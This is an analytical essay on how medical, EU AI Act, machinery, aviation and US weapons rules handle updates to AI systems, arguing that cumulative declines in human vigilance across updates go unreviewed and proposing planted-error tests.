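*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and switches to version 1 when these are missing. The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

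Version 2 detected 44.6% of patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1. It correctly cleared 88.0% of patients without it, compared with 86.6% for version 1. These gains could be due to chance. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients (96.7%).

The published figures are enough to calculate a compatibility score. Version 1 was right about 222 patients and version 2 about 228, and their results differed for ten. Version 2 must therefore have corrected eight errors and introduced two. It was still right about 220 of the 222 patients version 1 got right, a score of about 0.99, so most of what doctors learned from using version 1 probably still applies.

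The rules would have allowed a much worse update. The evidence had to show that version 2 detected more than 30% of patients with the disease, and that this rate was less than 10 percentage points below version 1's. If each later version were allowed to fall just under 10 points below its predecessor, the rate could drop in steps until it approached 30%, detecting about a quarter fewer patients than version 1 did. A plan should therefore state how much loss it allows over all updates together.

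The researchers also reused the 300 patients from the trial of version 1, which makes the comparison precise and inexpensive. However, a maker that tests many updates on the same patients can end up with a model that suits them but does less well on others. The study did not test doctors. About 10% of the patients lacked a lung-capacity measurement. For such patients, a doctor using version 2 would get a result from version 1, and should be able to see when this happens.

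Few makers have used predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan. Public documents described a way of notifying users for 74% of the plans. Of these, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, and 33% used a notice in the device's interface. The interface notice seems more useful, because someone who already knows a tool is unlikely to reread its instructions.

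### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Before selling one, the maker must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

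The EU AI Act explicitly allows pre-planned changes to systems that continue to learn, provided the maker defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed these plans must be. A regulator could check, for example, whether a maker followed a plan to retrain a cancer-detection tool every month on the same kind of scan and to release a version only if it missed no more than 10% of cancers on a fixed test. A plan that stated only that the tool would improve with experience would permit almost any change.

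The Act also requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule applies directly to a detection tool that learns from reports its own marks have influenced. It is less clear how far the rule covers a locked tool that the maker retrains once a year, although the same errors can return in the training data.

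The Act's rules on human oversight come closer to dealing with complacency. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Makers and employers therefore share responsibility for safe use, but the Act sets no minimum proportion of errors that the people overseeing a system must catch.

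If every radiologist in a hospital stopped checking areas the tool had not marked, the tool itself would not have changed, so there would be no substantial modification. The hospital would still have to monitor the tool's operation, and to suspend its use and notify the maker if it had reason to think the tool presented a serious risk. Those steps could lead to a review, but only if somebody noticed the problem.

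The EU AI Act's original timetable applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Makers have to check which timetable is in force for their product.

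Medical devices also have their own EU regulation, which defines significant change differently, so one update can raise two legal questions. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell static models. The reform would add change control plans like the American ones, but these would help only with changes that makers can foresee when they apply. Makers of the most innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

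### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase it does not define. If a machine-learning component of this kind performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes close, the maker cannot certify it alone and an independent body must assess it.

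The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes in intended ways. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. When workers teach a robot by demonstration, engineers therefore need to set firm limits on what a demonstration can change.

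The regulation requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines more narrowly than the AI Act does. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. A factory that rewrites a robot's control software could therefore become responsible for showing that its workers are still safe.

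The regulation also requires some machines to communicate their planned actions in a way that operators can understand, which is useful protection when a machine's behaviour changes. But if workers become bolder around a robot that stays the same, the regulation requires no new assessment, because nobody has modified the machine.

### Aircraft and air traffic control

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into levels in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. At level 1, the machine assists a person. Level 2 is human-AI teaming. In cooperation (2A), the machine carries out tasks that help the person reach her own goal. In collaboration (2B), the person and machine work towards a shared goal, need a shared understanding of the situation, and can redistribute tasks as it changes. At level 3, the machine acts much more independently.

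A runway assistant that suggests a sequence for the controller to accept would normally be at level 1. If it negotiated a new plan with her and took over some of the coordination, it could reach level 2B. Certifying it would then require much stronger evidence that the assistant and the controller each understood what the other was doing.

The guidance covers levels 1 and 2, but only for models that finish learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It treats learning AI as a separate problem that needs assurance during operation, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. Neither document gives manufacturers an established way to certify an aircraft system that learns in flight.

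Ordinary design changes follow older rules. A change that appreciably affects an aircraft's reliability, operation or another aspect of its airworthiness counts as major and needs closer review than a minor one. The applicant has to show that the changed aircraft meets the rules, and the authorities can require new pilot training. If pilots become less attentive but the design doesn't change, the design stays approved, and the airline is supposed to detect and respond to the new hazard through its safety management system.

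European rules for air traffic control define the system that a provider must keep safe as a combination of equipment, procedures and human resources. A provider that plans to change any of these must assess the change and notify the authority, which can review it. An airport that wanted one controller to do the work of two could therefore need a review even if no software changed.

This is probably the best model for a human-machine team, but it depends on somebody planning the change, and no one plans for controllers to spend less time checking recommendations. The provider must also set criteria for monitoring whether the changed service stays safe, which could include a simulator test like the one with 100 wrong orders.

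### US weapon systems

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires further testing when an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system changes after its initial operational tests. Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version, must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also identify any new operating states, which then need testing too. These requirements also apply to changes that come from machine learning.

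This approach holds the machine to a strict standard, but it can require a lot of testing. Suppose a software change gives a drone three new operating states, and testers want to try each with five types of terrain and four levels of communication. Testing every combination just once would take 60 tests.

The military has to show that trained operators can understand and control the weapon. The directive also calls for periodic review of training and procedures, so a change in how operators behave could lead to new training. But a change in operator behavior alone would not trigger the retesting that follows a change to the system.

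### Robots that improve themselves

Humanoid robots could make all of these rules harder to apply, because so many parts of them can change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, describes a robot's state by its control policy, perception, memory, way of organising tasks, and body. The robot acts with this state fixed in a fast loop lasting milliseconds to seconds, and uses its experience to update the state in a slow loop lasting hours to months.

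Most current humanoids do not keep learning after training. The survey describes a safer kind of self-improvement, in which an update takes effect only if it passes a check within limits that people have set. The check uses a world model, a learned simulation of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Nguyen and colleagues find that responsibility for such checks is gradually moving from people to world models. This makes frequent updates practical, but a robot that wrongly predicts how people move could approve a dangerous update because its world model contains the same error.

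Researchers have identified two gaps in existing safeguards. First, robots have no explicit rule that stops an update from removing an ability critical to safety. For example, a robot might learn to carry trays faster but become slightly worse at stopping for a child. Second, safeguards largely overlook changes in the robot's body. A worn knee joint can lengthen the stopping distance even if the software stays the same.

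There is also no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids, and no standard way to evaluate robots while conditions keep changing. A certifier therefore has no agreed test to put in a standard. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, the temporary downsides of adapting, and how often updates make it less safe. These measures would be useful, but a standard for a robot that works in a home or factory would also need to include measures of how the people around it respond to each version.

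Some forgetting is desirable, because a robot should stop reaching for the old cupboard after someone rearranges the kitchen. A standard that prohibited all loss of ability would prevent this. Instead, a standard could list the few abilities that no update may weaken, such as stopping when somebody falls in front of the robot.

### When only the people change

| Rules | What triggers a new review? | Who must show that users can still work safely? | Does a change in people alone trigger it? |
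|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A significant change outside the approved plan | The maker | No |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | The maker, while the employer provides competent overseers | No, though monitoring can lead to action |
| EU machinery | An unplanned change that adds risk and needs certain new protections | Whoever makes the change | No |
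| Aircraft design | A change to the approved design, with closer review if it is major | The company seeking approval | No, though the airline must manage the hazard |
| EU air traffic control | A planned change to equipment, procedures or staff | The service provider | Yes, if the provider planned it |
| US weapons | A change to the system after operational testing | The military | No, though training gets periodic review |

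Most of these rules treat people's habits as something to monitor rather than certify. A reasonable argument for this is that a manufacturer in France cannot control how closely a radiologist in Ohio looks at a scan, and it would be unfair to withdraw a tool everywhere because one hospital let its standards slip.

But monitoring often starts only when something has gone visibly wrong. US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to, including through user error. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event. If a hospital's miss rate rose from 8% to 10% because radiologists were checking less, there might be no single case that anyone would report.

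A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring action when people's measured performance changes. For example, the certificate for a detection tool could require each hospital to plant 100 of the tool's errors in its radiologists' ordinary work every year. If the radiologists caught fewer than 70, the hospital would have to retrain them and tell the regulator. If this happened at many hospitals using the same version, the regulator would review the tool. Hospitals would have an incentive to make the planted cases easy, so somebody else should choose them.

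### The case for advance approval, and against it

The main benefit of approving changes in advance is speed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that improvements like those in Fibresolve could otherwise take years to reach patients. Delay can be dangerous when the current version has a known fault. Suppose a tool misses 20 cancers a month that a corrected version would find. If even a simple fix had to wait six months for a second review, the tool would miss 120 of these cancers in the meantime.

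Advance approval also requires the maker to commit to a test and a pass mark before it sees the results, so it cannot search afterwards for a measure on which the new version happens to do well. Hospitals can read a summary of the approved plan before they buy. Without such a plan, a maker may put off improvements to avoid the paperwork and then release many changes at once, which users find harder to follow.

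These benefits are real but still mostly unproven. Only about one in twenty recent AI devices had a plan, and a plan does not help with a fault nobody foresaw. Fibresolve's update shows that the process can produce a careful, compatible change, but not that the change improved patients' outcomes.

The most serious objection is that makers test each change separately, but the effects of those changes on people add up. Suppose a tool misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers. Radiologists find half of the cancers it misses and recall every patient whose cancer it marks. The maker then releases three updates, each of which makes the tool more accurate but leads radiologists to check unmarked areas a little less.

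| Version | Cancers the tool misses per 1,000 | Share of these that radiologists catch | Cancers the team misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Update 1 | 90 | 42% | 52 |
| Update 2 | 80 | 32% | 54 |
| Update 3 | 70 | 20% | 56 |

Each update passes its test because the tool misses fewer cancers than before. No hospital would notice the team missing two more cancers per 1,000. But after three updates, the human-machine team misses 12% more cancers than it did with the original tool, even though the tool itself misses 30% fewer.

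The FDA's impact assessment and comparison with the original version could each miss this problem. The assessment is supposed to cover the cumulative impact of all planned changes, but the maker writes it before anyone has used the updates. The comparison would catch a gradual decline in the software, but the software in the example never declines.

Reviewing every change again would not solve the problem either, because a regulator that tested only the software would approve the same three updates, just more slowly. A better approach would keep advance approval but limit how far the team may change. A plan could allow three updates, or updates that together alter 5% of the tool's answers, before the maker has to repeat the original test with people who have been using the tool. In the example, detecting the difference between 50 and 56 missed cancers would require a test with tens of thousands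 of cancers, so the test should instead measure how often radiologists catch the tool's errors. A test with 100 planted errors would clearly show a fall from 50% to 20%.

A maker could release an urgent fix before running this test, provided it completed the test soon afterwards. Makers that update often would do most of the testing, which seems fair, since their users have the most to relearn.
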